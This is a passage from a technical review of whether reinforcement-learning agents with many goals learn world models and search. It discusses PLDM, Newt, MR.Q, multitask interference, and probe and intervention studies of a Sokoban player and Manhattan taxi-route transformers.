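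The comparison in Two-Rooms probably favours PLDM somewhat. Sobal and colleagues tuned its learning rate and the weights of its training terms separately for most of the datasets, but used one group of settings for each rival. Maes and colleagues also say that PLDM needs extensive tuning for each environment and dataset. Tuning GCIQL separately for each dataset might have narrowed the gap, though the short training trajectories would still not have reached distant goals.

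These results are mixed for the idea of one model serving many goals. The world model makes good use of small or poor datasets and needs no further training for a new destination. But HILP needs no further training for a new destination either, and once it has enough data, it matches or beats the world model without planning. The experiments also don't show how many goals an agent would need before a shared model would start to beat separate heuristics, because they never vary the number of goals or train a separate heuristic for each one.

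### The price of planning at every step

Sobal and colleagues also timed three of the methods in Two-Rooms. An episode of 200 steps took 16.0 seconds with PLDM, 3.6 with GCIQL and 4.0 with HIQL, so planning took about 4.4 times as long as the faster policy.

Planning less often saves most of this time. When PLDM made a new plan every four steps, an episode took 4.8 seconds and PLDM kept 95% of its original success rate. With a new plan every 16 steps, an episode took 2.6 seconds, less than with either policy, and PLDM kept 90%. At 32 steps, the time fell only to 2.2 seconds and the success rate dropped to 62% of the original, probably because errors build up when the agent follows a plan for too long without a new observation.

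Planning with a learned model is fairly easy in Two-Rooms. The agent moves in straight lines and has no momentum, so a plan stays accurate for many steps. A robot on slippery ground might have to replan far more often.

### Changing one sign to avoid a target

Sobal and colleagues tested an instruction like "keep away from the floor polisher" by adding a second agent that chased the first along the shortest path. The first agent succeeded if it stayed at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps.

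PLDM needed no new training to avoid a chaser. The researchers used the chaser's position as the goal and reversed the sign of the cost, so the planner looked for actions that took the agent as far away as possible. Each plan treats the chaser as stationary, but replanning at each step corrects for its movement. For HILP, they reversed the direction that the policy should follow. PLDM escaped more reliably than HILP and was farther from the chaser at the end of the episode.

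The test with a chaser left out the four goal-conditioned methods because they cannot represent a state to avoid. The instruction to avoid a state adds a single bit to the planner's goal, whereas a goal-conditioned policy would need training on a new type of goal. One could give such a policy a faraway destination whenever the chaser came close, but choosing a good destination is itself a planning problem.

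This test supports using one world model for many kinds of goal more directly than the two-room results do. But it adds only one new task, and avoidance just reverses the distance that PLDM already computes. The study also leaves out forward-backward representations, which can express avoidance too. A request such as "visit the canteen, then the storeroom" would need a cost function that tracks what the agent has already done.

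### Mazes with the walls moved

Sobal and colleagues changed the environment in the last experiment. A ball rolls through a maze on a four-by-four grid in which between half and three quarters of the cells are open. There are 38,506 such layouts before excluding those with cut-off cells. The researchers trained the methods on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts and tested them on 40 others. Each training set had 1 million transitions, so sets with more layouts had fewer journeys per layout. The agents received a view of the maze from above and the ball's velocity.

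When training and testing used the same single layout, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. On unseen layouts, only PLDM was reliable, even after training on just five layouts. With its full training objective, it succeeded 98.7% of the time in that setting. Every method except PLDM got worse as test mazes differed in more cells from the closest training maze.

HILP lost its advantage in new mazes because its learned distances were mostly noise there. In mazes from training, they had increased smoothly along the routes the ball could take. The distance between two places depends on the whole maze, since one new wall can turn a short trip into a long detour. But the effect of a single push depends only on what is near the ball, so a model of single steps can stay correct when walls elsewhere move.

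Some of PLDM's advantage may come from its network design. In the mazes, its encoder and predictor keep the image's spatial arrangement. The predictor, which has only about 20,000 parameters, applies the same small filters at every position, which suits an environment where walls work the same way everywhere. Sobal and colleagues did not give the other methods a comparable spatial design, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of searching from that of predicting locally.

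As in the maze example from the 2019 argument, the walls are part of the input, so PLDM stores how a ball moves among walls rather than a map of the test maze. It gets the walls from the image and searches for a route. A direct policy would have to compute the right first move from the image in one pass through the network. So planning's clearest advantage in the study is in new environments, and this result is little evidence of how many goals justify a shared model of one building.

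### Later tests and stronger rivals

Sobal and colleagues tested only navigation. They list robot manipulation, partly observable environments and prediction errors that accumulate over long tasks as open questions. Researchers have since tested PLDM on manipulation, where it did worse. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) reports that PLDM succeeded 93.7% of the time in a version of Two-Rooms, but 76.1% at pushing a T-shaped block into place and 57.3% at moving a cube with a robot arm. The paper's own world model, also used for planning, reached 100%, 89.1% and 79.3% on the same tasks.

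Maes and colleagues compared PLDM with GCBC, GCIQL and a related goal-conditioned method in the same four environments as *Delta-JEPA*. Their Two-Rooms goals lay only 25 steps ahead in a recorded journey, so the comparison didn't include the distant goals that goal-conditioned policies had failed to reach, and it doesn't settle whether those policies can stitch. Neither paper repeated the test on mazes with moved walls.

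Maes and colleagues also found that their own model planned worse than PLDM in Two-Rooms, even though a linear readout recovered the agent's position equally well from both models. They suggest that the fault is in the predictions or the planning procedure. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, identify one such fault in planners of this type. The planner scores a sequence of actions by its final state, but the agent executes only the first part before planning again. Scoring the state at the end of that part fixed the problem in Two-Rooms and in block-pushing. PLDM's original cost function adds up the distances at every step, so it doesn't depend entirely on a final state that the agent may never reach.

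Goal-conditioned methods have also improved. In a medium-sized ant maze, *QHyer* (2026) shows a policy reaching the goal by combining pieces of journeys from different regions, without a planner. An older value-based method reached the goal too. These are illustrated routes in a different maze, so they don't overturn the ranking in Two-Rooms, but they show that combining pieces this way doesn't require search at run time.

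Other researchers build the missing long journeys explicitly. *Generative Trajectory Stitching Through Diffusion Composition* (Luo et al., 2025) divides journeys into overlapping chunks and trains one generative model to make neighbouring chunks fit together, so that the model can compose routes for new tasks. *ASTRO* (2025) uses a model of the environment's dynamics to join recorded journeys into new training data. A policy trained on that data can benefit from a world model without searching it when it acts, so we can't tell which design an agent uses from its good performance on distant goals.

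Planners can also use value functions. The planner in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) uses a learned estimate of the time to the goal and considers eight possible futures. With a version of PLDM as its world model, it succeeded in 99.0% of attempts in a Two-Rooms variant called Slip, 84.5% in one with a trap and 56.0% in one with a locked door. Replacing PLDM with the model of Maes and colleagues raised the success rate to 99.5% with the trap and 71.0% with the locked door, but the averages over all nine tasks were close, at 63.3% and 66.8%. The same learned time estimate can guide the search towards many different goals.

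## One model for hundreds of control tasks: Newt and its model-free rival

The maze planners pursued different destinations with the same body and physics. Researchers have also trained single models on tasks as different as making a two-legged figure walk, opening a desk drawer and playing Ms. Pacman. Across such tasks, the body and physics can change as well as the goal, so the effort of learning the model may no longer stay fixed as tasks are added.

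### From 80 tasks to 200

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained a single world model with 317 million parameters on 80 simulated tasks. Fifty came from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects on a table, and 30 from DMControl, a collection of simple bodies that walk, swim or balance. The training data was 545 million transitions from 240 agents, each trained on only one task.

Larger models did better. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score was 16.0 with 1 million parameters, 49.5 with 5 million, 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million.

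TD-MPC2 learned a short list of numbers for each task, called a task embedding, and fed it into every part of the network. After training, tasks that involved the same body or objects had more similar embeddings than tasks with the same objective, such as running. This suggests that the knowledge shared across tasks was mainly about how particular bodies and objects move.

Newt is the successor to TD-MPC2. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, together with MMBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks in ten domains, from robot arms and walking robots to mazes and Atari games. Newt gathers its own experience in all 200 tasks while it trains, instead of relying only on recordings.

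Newt is given a written instruction for each task, which describes the body and its controls and then states the goal, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location." CLIP, an existing network for text and images, turns the instruction into 512 numbers. Without instructions, Newt's average score fell from 0.438 to 0.371 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was largest where the observations alone don't identify the task, for example when the same robot arm at the same desk might have to move any of several objects.

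### What the tasks share

Newt uses the same weights for all 200 tasks. It pads every observation to 128 numbers and every action to 16, and ignores the padding. The standard version has about 20 million parameters.

| Part | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 512 numbers that describe the situation | 2.2 million |
| Transition predictor | The next 512 numbers, given an action | 2.6 million |
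| Reward predictor | The reward for one step | 2.2 million |
| Five value functions | The total discounted reward to come | 11.1 million |
| Policy | A suggested action | 2.1 million |

Only the encoder and the transition predictor count as a world model here, and they hold 24% of the parameters. The value functions, which depend on the goal, hold 55%. The transition predictor also receives the instruction, so Newt could predict different physics for two tasks with the same robot.

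Newt therefore has to learn new rewards and values for any goal its training tasks don't cover, whereas the maze planner PLDM only needed an image of the new destination.

To choose an action, Newt considers 512 sequences of three actions. Its policy suggests 24 of them, and the rest are random samples. The transition predictor works out where each sequence leads, and the planner gives it the score

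r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q,

where r₀ to r₂ are the predicted rewards, γ is the discount factor and Q is the predicted value of everything after the third step. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats this for six rounds. It then carries out one action and starts again. Each decision takes more than 9,000 single-step predictions.

Most of the score comes from the value function, Q. For an episode of 500 steps, the paper's rule of thumb sets γ to 0.99. If a task gives one point per step, the total discounted reward approaches 100 points, of which the first three steps contribute only 2.97. Q supplies the other 97%. Q is a stored estimate for one goal, so Newt's search mostly refines a heuristic that training has already produced.

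A longer search would depend more on the transition predictor, whose errors accumulate. Hansen and colleagues tested this by running Newt's long plans without feedback from the environment. Newt kept an average of 24% of its usual performance after 48 steps in four tasks, and 60% after 24 steps in four others. They describe these plans as closely matching normal planning in most tasks, but the averages don't support that.

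### Newt against 200 separate agents

Hansen and colleagues also trained a separate TD-MPC2 agent for each task. Each group of agents in the comparison below trained for the same total number of steps as Newt, so at 100 million steps each task had received about 500,000 in either design.

| Domain and number of tasks | Newt, 20 million steps | Separate agents, 20 million | Newt, 100 million steps | Separate agents, 100 million |
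|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains (200) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| ManiSkill3, mostly robot arms (36) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Meta-World, one robot arm (49) | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| RoboDesk, one arm at one desk (6) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| MuJoCo, assorted bodies (6) | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Box2D, walkers and a lunar lander (8) | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Atari games (27) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

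Sharing one model saved no data overall. The separate agents were ahead at both budgets and reached 0.80 with a billion steps in total. Newt also used 4,020 demonstrations from the fully trained separate agents, and its total excludes the billion steps those agents took.

Part of the gap may come from Newt training less on each step of data. Newt makes 0.075 updates per step with 1,024 samples in each, or about 77 samples per step. TD-MPC2's default is one update per step with 256 samples. If the separate agents used that default, they trained on more than three times as many samples per step.

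Newt needs far less storage than separate agents. TD-MPC2 normally uses 5 million parameters for a single task, so 200 such agents would hold a billion, 50 times as many as Newt. Newt is smaller than a set of separate agents once there are five or more tasks, but this comparison overstates its advantage because its scores are lower.

These results are about sharing rather than search, because the separate agents also plan. Finding out whether a shared design needs search requires comparing Newt with a shared agent that never plans.

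### MR.Q: learning to predict without planning

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with MR.Q, a model-free method. MR.Q has an encoder, a policy and two value functions. During training, additional outputs predict the next encoded state, the reward and whether the episode will end, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors in these predictions. The policy and value functions do not use the predictions themselves.

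With 10 million steps and five training runs per method, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten domains of MMBench. It stayed ahead in longer runs of up to 50 million steps and needed less computing time to reach a given score. When each method trained on all 200 tasks together, MR.Q learned faster at first, scoring 0.11 against 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two finished at similar scores.

MR.Q also transferred better to 28 tasks that neither agent had trained on. Before any further training, it scored 0.13 and Newt scored 0.09. After 200,000 steps on each new task, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt 0.55, with MR.Q ahead on 17 of the 28.

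So a shared model can handle hundreds of tasks without search at least as well as this planner does. This is compatible with the proof that sufficiently capable agents encode a model of their environment, since the proof doesn't require agents to plan with that model. *PWM* also avoids searching over action sequences. It learns a world model for many tasks and uses the model's gradients to train policies.

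But MMBench is a limited test of search because Newt plans only three steps ahead. We can infer little from a tie with Newt about tasks that require finding a long route. Obando-Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to long-horizon environments.

Newt's planner is also useful in its own results. Newt generally did worse when Hansen and colleagues let it act on its policy alone, though MuJoCo was an exception. This is compatible with MR.Q's results, because planning can make up for a mediocre policy even if better training can produce one that doesn't need planning. MR.Q doesn't plan, but it also trains its policy and values differently from Newt, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of search.

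### How much the predictions and the baseline matter

Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed MR.Q's encoder to measure the benefit of learning to predict. This left the model-free algorithm TD3, which received the raw observations and the encoded instruction. MR.Q beat TD3 in three of four domains and tied in the fourth.

The encoder also gave the agent a more varied description of its situation. In the extended DMControl domain, capturing 95% of the variation in MR.Q's features took 89 independent directions with the encoder and 21 without it. In MuJoCo the figures were 66 and 15. Removing the encoder takes away both the extra layers and the training to predict, so this test alone can't show which of them helps.

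In a separate, more direct experiment, the researchers added predictive learning to PPO, another model-free algorithm, in two single tasks with simulated bodies. This improved results at all four network sizes. Without it, larger networks performed little or no better, and sometimes worse.

Most surprisingly, TD3 without the encoder matched or beat Newt in all four domains at 10 million steps, despite having no world model, planning or predictive learning. By contrast, Hansen and colleagues had found that Newt beat FastTD3, a version of TD3 for many parallel simulations, over 100 million steps.

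Newt's training schedule may explain some of the difference. Early in training, planning works worse than the policy learned from demonstrations because the value functions are still inaccurate. Newt keeps its planner close to that policy at first and relaxes the constraint between 2 and 12 million steps. If Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept this schedule, the planner was still partly constrained when their runs ended at 10 million steps. Newt also relies on demonstrations in four ways, so running without them would put it at a further disadvantage.

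The comparison is good evidence that Newt uses its first 10 million steps inefficiently. It is weaker evidence against planning with world models in general, because the separate TD-MPC2 agents also plan with learned models and scored far higher than Newt with the same amount of data.

### When more tasks help

There is good reason to expect a shared world model to benefit from more tasks. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* that the same physical laws hold whatever a robot is trying to do. Running forwards and running backwards require opposite actions from the same standing pose, so the two tasks pull a shared policy in opposite directions. But pushing off with the left foot has the same effect in both, so each task supplies useful data for predicting it. Different tasks also take the robot into different situations, which makes the model less likely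 to fit only a narrow range of them.

Liu and colleagues tested this on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Their method, EZ-M, learns a shared model and uses tree search to choose actions. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), a study of large model-free value functions, lists nine HumanoidBench tasks that use exactly the same body, including walking, crawling, climbing stairs and clearing hurdles. With a limit of 1 million steps, EZ-M did better than all the other methods compared. Liu and colleagues also report that adding tasks made EZ-M learn more from each step, while model-free methods levelled off or got worse.

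Of these experiments, this one is the closest to many errands in one building, and it supports the idea that additional goals help make a shared model worthwhile. But EZ-M also shares its policy, reward predictor and value functions across tasks, and those parts can still receive conflicting signals. Its advantage may come partly from how it trains them. For example, its policy learns to imitate the actions that the tree search selects.

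Model-free methods don't always perform worse with more tasks either. Obando-Ceron and colleagues report that the study of large value functions found substantial gains across many tasks when it combined greater size with a better way of representing values and explicit limits on the network. MR.Q's results on 200 tasks suggest the same.

### How tasks interfere with one another

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *One Model for All Tasks*, when they trained a single model, UniZero, on eight Atari games. UniZero uses a transformer to predict what happens next and a tree search to choose actions. It learned Pong and Hero without trouble, but its scores in Seaquest and ChopperCommand rose at first and then collapsed.

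During the failure, many more of the network's units became almost inactive, and the numbers in the encoded state grew out of control. Pu and colleagues conclude that the network had lost much of its ability to learn. They attribute this to training signals from the easier games overwhelming those from the harder ones.

*Gradient conflict* is one way this can happen. A task's gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights for that task, and training on several tasks adds their gradients together. Suppose one game needs a shared weight to rise by 3 units and another needs it to fall by 1. The sum raises it by 2, so the second game gets worse. With millions of weights, two tasks conflict when their gradients g₁ and g₂ point more than 90 degrees apart, or

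cos(g₁, g₂) < 0.

A network can get worse at an old task while it learns a new one, unlike a road map, which stays just as accurate when someone asks for another destination. Eight tasks form 28 pairs that could conflict in this way, and 200 tasks form 19,900. Many of these pairs will not conflict, and a larger network has more room to keep the tasks separate, but the earlier counts of bits left out this problem.

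Newt's scores may show a slight effect of this kind. Between 20 and 100 million steps, its average score over all tasks rose from 0.31 to 0.44, but its score fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on RoboDesk and from 0.14 to 0.13 on Atari. Drops this small could also be due to chance.

Telling UniZero which game it was playing didn't solve the problem. Pu and colleagues had the most success with a *mixture of experts*, which replaces some shared layers with several parallel networks and a switch that sends each input to a few of them, so two games can use partly different weights. The improved model, ScaleZero, performed about as well on 26 Atari games as agents that had each trained on a single game.

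*Mixture-of-World Models* uses a similar design. It combines a shared core with task-specific experts, and groups tasks by their gradients to decide how to divide the parameters.

Pu and colleagues also tried adding small sets of new weights during training and focusing on the tasks the model had not yet mastered. On 18 DMControl tasks, the model performed nearly as well as specialists while using 71.5% as many steps.

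Experts and extra weights reduce interference by sharing less of the model between tasks. If each new kind of task needs its own expert, part of the supposedly fixed model size grows with the number of kinds of task. Hansen and colleagues likewise conjecture that further tasks will require proportionally larger models. If 20 million parameters are right for 200 tasks, each additional task would need another 100,000. That is a fiftieth of a separate 5-million-parameter agent, so a shared model could still be much smaller than a set of separate agents.

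### Many goals or many environments

EZ-M's humanoid tasks share a great deal of physics, while Pong and Seaquest have different rules. In the road-map example, the equivalent would be adding cities instead of destinations. Suppose K destinations are spread evenly over E cities, and each city needs a map of m bits. The search program is the same everywhere and hardly affects the total, so maps with search take fewer bits than separate tables when

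K / E > m / (h − g),

where h is again the size of one table and g the bits needed to name a destination. For cities of 10,000 junctions, the right-hand side is about 26.6 destinations per city.

With 200 destinations in one city, the map, the search program and the destinations take about 544,000 bits, while the tables take 4 million. If the same 200 destinations are spread over ten cities, 20 in each, the ten maps bring the shared total to 5.3 million bits. The tables still take 4 million bits, which is now the smaller total, because each map serves only 20 destinations instead of 200.

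MMBench has an average of 20 tasks per domain, but its domains are not environments in this sense. Meta-World's 49 tasks all use the same arm, with different objects, while the 27 Atari games have little in common beyond their controls. Hansen and colleagues suggest that Newt does poorly in Atari, MuJoCo and Box2D because the tasks within each domain have so little in common.

The comparison with separate agents only partly supports that explanation. At 100 million steps, Newt's deficit was 0.54 in Box2D and 0.44 in MuJoCo, compared with 0.20 in Meta-World and 0.08 in ManiSkill3. But it was 0.29 in RoboDesk, where all six tasks use the same desk and the same arm. Sharing an environment with five other tasks evidently wasn't enough to prevent a deficit, possibly because training on 194 tasks from other environments changed the same weights.

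Real environments also have more in common than ten unrelated street maps. A network can store some facts about contact, momentum and gravity once and use them for many bodies. If training finds these shared facts, the network has less to learn about each new body.

### Learning new tasks and keeping the old ones

If a model has learned something common to many tasks, it should learn new ones faster. Hansen and colleagues tested this by taking a TD-MPC2 model trained on 70 tasks and training a separate copy on each of ten new tasks. After 20,000 steps, the copies did about twice as well as agents trained from scratch.

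Newt showed a similar benefit on 20 new tasks. Before any further training, it scored 0.192, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps on each task, Newt scored 0.868 and the agent that started untrained scored 0.480.

The wording of the instruction sometimes kept Newt from using skills it had learned. In six pushing tasks with unfamiliar objects, it succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named the object correctly and 21.0% when the instruction used "cube", a word from training. But in picking tasks, it succeeded 10.5% of the time with the correct name and never with "cube". Newt had learned only one fixed instruction for each of its 200 tasks, which is little data for learning what the words mean. An agent can therefore fail at a new goal because it can't interpret the instruction, even if its world model has the right physics.

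These tests allow the agent to forget its earlier tasks. Keeping a separate copy of the agent for each new task also loses the storage advantage of sharing, since ten new tasks require ten more full sets of weights. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) addresses the harder problem of teaching one model ten new tasks at once. It starts from TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and aims to learn the new tasks quickly while largely preserving performance on the old ones. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses MMBench2, the 210-task successor to MMBench, and its tests of further training cover ten familiar tasks and ten new ones.

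## Two trained networks examined: a Sokoban player and a taxi-route predictor

PLDM, Newt and EZ-M have a world model and a planner by design. The prediction that diverse tasks favour search concerns networks that were not built with either. Researchers have examined two such networks, one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and one that predicts taxi routes through Manhattan. For each network, the important questions are whether it has a world model, whether it searches, and whether having many goals caused either.

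### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so one push can leave a box stuck in a corner and the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is about a network that learned the game over 250 million steps without a model. The network is recurrent and has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board. It updates these numbers three times before each move.

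The researchers used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that make predictions from weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". They did far better than probes given the raw board instead, so they were not just working out the answers from the visible position. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, similarly ask for a check that a supposed world model isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

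Put together over the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing.

Even a good probe may pick up information that the network never uses. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives this as a reason to intervene on a network as well as probe it. Bush and colleagues intervened on the Sokoban player in 200 levels with a short and a long route to walk, and in 200 more with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the player took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one.

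With these edits in the last layer, the player solved the level by walking the long way in 98.8% of attempts and by pushing the box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. In the first layer, edits to the box's route were much less reliable, succeeding in 56.2% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for random edits. So the plans steer the player, though the probes may not capture everything that determines a box's route.

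Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The plan read by the probes matched the player's later behaviour more and more closely over those updates. During training, the network became able to solve more levels after such a pause at about the same time as the plans appeared.

The network extended its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, developing several routes at once. In some levels it first formed a direct route that wasn't feasible, then replaced it with a longer one. This is good evidence of search, but the evidence that the network compares alternatives comes from selected examples instead of a success rate, so it is weaker than the evidence for the plans themselves.

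It is less clear whether the network has a full world model. The probes show what the player will do and where the boxes will go, but not what would happen if the player departed from the plan. In a few examples, the network changed its plan when walls appeared or disappeared, which suggests that it has learned the rules in a form it can use.

### Many levels and one kind of goal

The Sokoban player has the same kind of goal in every level, which is to push four boxes onto four targets. Each arrangement of targets could count as a new goal, but the walls change along with the targets, so the study can't separate the effect of many goals from the effect of many environments.

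The level is also visible in the input, as in the maze example from the 2019 argument, so the network has to store a short rule for how pushing works but nothing about any particular level. A table of moves would be much larger. Suppose a level has 30 open squares. Four boxes can stand on them in 27,405 ways, and the player can stand on any of the other 26 squares, which makes 712,530 positions. At 2 bits per move, the table for one level takes about 1.4 million bits, and the next level needs another table. Search can therefore be worthwhile here even with a single goal.

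The network's design probably also helped. Recurrence lets it reuse one routine at every update, which Vendrov had seen as a strong reason to expect search. The network also arranges its internal values in a grid that matches the board, which suits a search that spreads from square to square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without recurrence, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

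### Taxi routes through one city

The taxi networks are closer to the case of many errands in one building. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "south-west". The networks received no map, so they had to store whatever they learned about the streets.

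There were three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest path for each of 2.9 million taxi rides, the second contained 31 million shortest paths under simulated traffic, and the third contained 91 million random walks, each labelled with the place where it ended.

All three networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs. The first network's routes were also the true shortest path 97% of the time. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations in more than 90% of cases.

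However, legal turns are weak evidence that the predictor has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

They therefore compared two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The same turns must be possible after both. The test sampled 30 continuations after the first route and counted a failure if the network gave any turn in any of them a probability below 1% after the second. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

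| Training routes | Pairs that passed the same-place test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, detours at 1% of turns | Valid, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 5% | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

For the network trained on shortest paths, a single detour seems to have usually been enough to make a route invalid. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so with detours at 1% of turns, about 68% of such routes would meet none, which is almost exactly the share that stayed valid.

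Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only where a route would otherwise be impossible. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that pointed the wrong way or passed over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, those routes produced a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

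The same-place test is hard for the random-walk network to pass because each pair must pass all 30 checks. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, only half the pairs would pass. The result also depends on the threshold. When the test rejected only turns with a probability below 0.01%, the random-walk network passed 79% of the time and still recognised 97% of the continuations that distinguish two different places. Neither the strictness of the test nor its threshold explains the shortest-path network's poor performance under detours.

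### Shortest routes without a map

The network found 97% of shortest paths despite its bad map, perhaps because it had stored something close to a table of turns for each destination. The test used new pairs of origins and destinations, but the destinations themselves had appeared in training. On average, the shortest-path data contain about 24,000 turns toward each destination, or five for every intersection in Manhattan. Coverage is uneven because taxis favour some streets, but the route for a new pair will often pass through intersections where the training data include the correct turn toward that destination.

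The networks also had plenty of room for tables. Storing one of eight directions takes 3 bits, so full tables for every intersection and destination take about 63 million bits, and even the smallest network had 89.3 million parameters. Counted the same way as the road map, a list of Manhattan's streets takes about 149,000 bits. Together with a 10,000-bit search program, it becomes smaller than the tables at 12 destinations. The network had thousands of destinations and still didn't learn a reliable map from shortest paths. Evidently, having far more destinations than the break-even number isn't enough to make a network learn a reliable map when it has ample storage.

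Complete tables would still have worked after a detour, though, since they give a turn at every intersection. The failures suggest that the network's choices also depended on the recent sequence of moves, which a detour disrupts.

These results are consistent with the theorem that broadly competent agents encode a model of their environment. The taxi networks aren't broadly competent, since the only goal they accept is a destination, and two of them fail to reach it after a wrong turn. Failure also doesn't prove that a network has no map. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may encode more about its environment than its choices reveal, for instance if it makes planning errors, and that probes may find this information where their own method doesn't.

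### The map found in 2026

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) overturned part of the 2024 conclusion. It returned to the taxi routes with a network about the same size as the smallest one from 2024, but with 48 layers instead of 12. Adding layers improved performance substantially, while widening them made almost no difference. The paper also tested shorter trips, so that a failure to plan far ahead wouldn't be mistaken for a faulty map.

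Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the activations of the original random-walk network. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network also represented the streets, they inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, gave the network a turn to make, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%, so the network does hold a world model.

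The network also uses its map to choose turns. In 200 scenes, Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of the scenes, the network then chose the turn that would be right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so only 8% of the time when the edit used a random intersection.

The network chooses among legal turns using what the paper calls a goal compass, a pattern that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. When the researchers removed this pattern, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

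So the network seems to hold a good map and steer by a rule much like "move toward the target" in the perfect grid city. Manhattan is close to a grid. The network tracks the taxi's position by predicting where each turn has led, but the mechanisms Beckmann and colleagues describe don't require it to compare the results of alternative routes. There could be a search elsewhere in the network, and the network's depth doesn't rule one out. Even a search that spread only one intersection per layer could cover 48 turns, and the median trip in the map test was 32.

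The network has a good internal map but produced a bad drawing because its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can take over. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. These situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test, where they led to 57.4% of the illegal turns. In 146 failing and passing pairs from the same-place test, the network represented the right intersection after both routes, and the failures came later, during the continuations.

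Strengthening the network's representation of the correct position throughout a ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Under heavy detours, it raised success only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of position is therefore a well-supported cause of the failures, but about three quarters of the failures under heavy detours remained after this intervention.

### The same city with different training routes

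Only the network trained on random walks had a faithful map. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on the other two networks, counting an intersection only if they could read it correctly at least 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths passed for 12.7% of intersections, and the one trained with traffic passed for 17.1%. Probes recovered the next intersection in 23.5% of cases for the shortest-path network and 12.2% for the traffic network, compared with 89.2% for the random-walk network. The shortest-path and traffic networks still had a working goal compass.

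This comparison is the most informative one about the effect of many goals. All three networks were trained on one city with a great many destinations, but only the one trained on random walks learned an accurate map. A random walk takes bad turns as often as good ones, so predicting it requires knowing every exit from every intersection, whereas a shortest path includes only the turns worth taking. There was also about three times as much random-walk data as traffic data, which may explain part of the difference. Network size probably doesn't, because a random-walk network with 88 million parameters did nearly as well as the one with 1.5 billion.

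The training objective also matters. Training a smaller network to also predict its own next internal state, as the 2025 paper proposed, raised its score for recovering streets from 81.9% to 94.8%. PLDM has a similar objective. By adding this objective, the designers had partly gone back to building a world model into the network.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the number of goals in a fixed environment and then examines the network for both a world model and search. Several experiments come close to varying only the number of goals.

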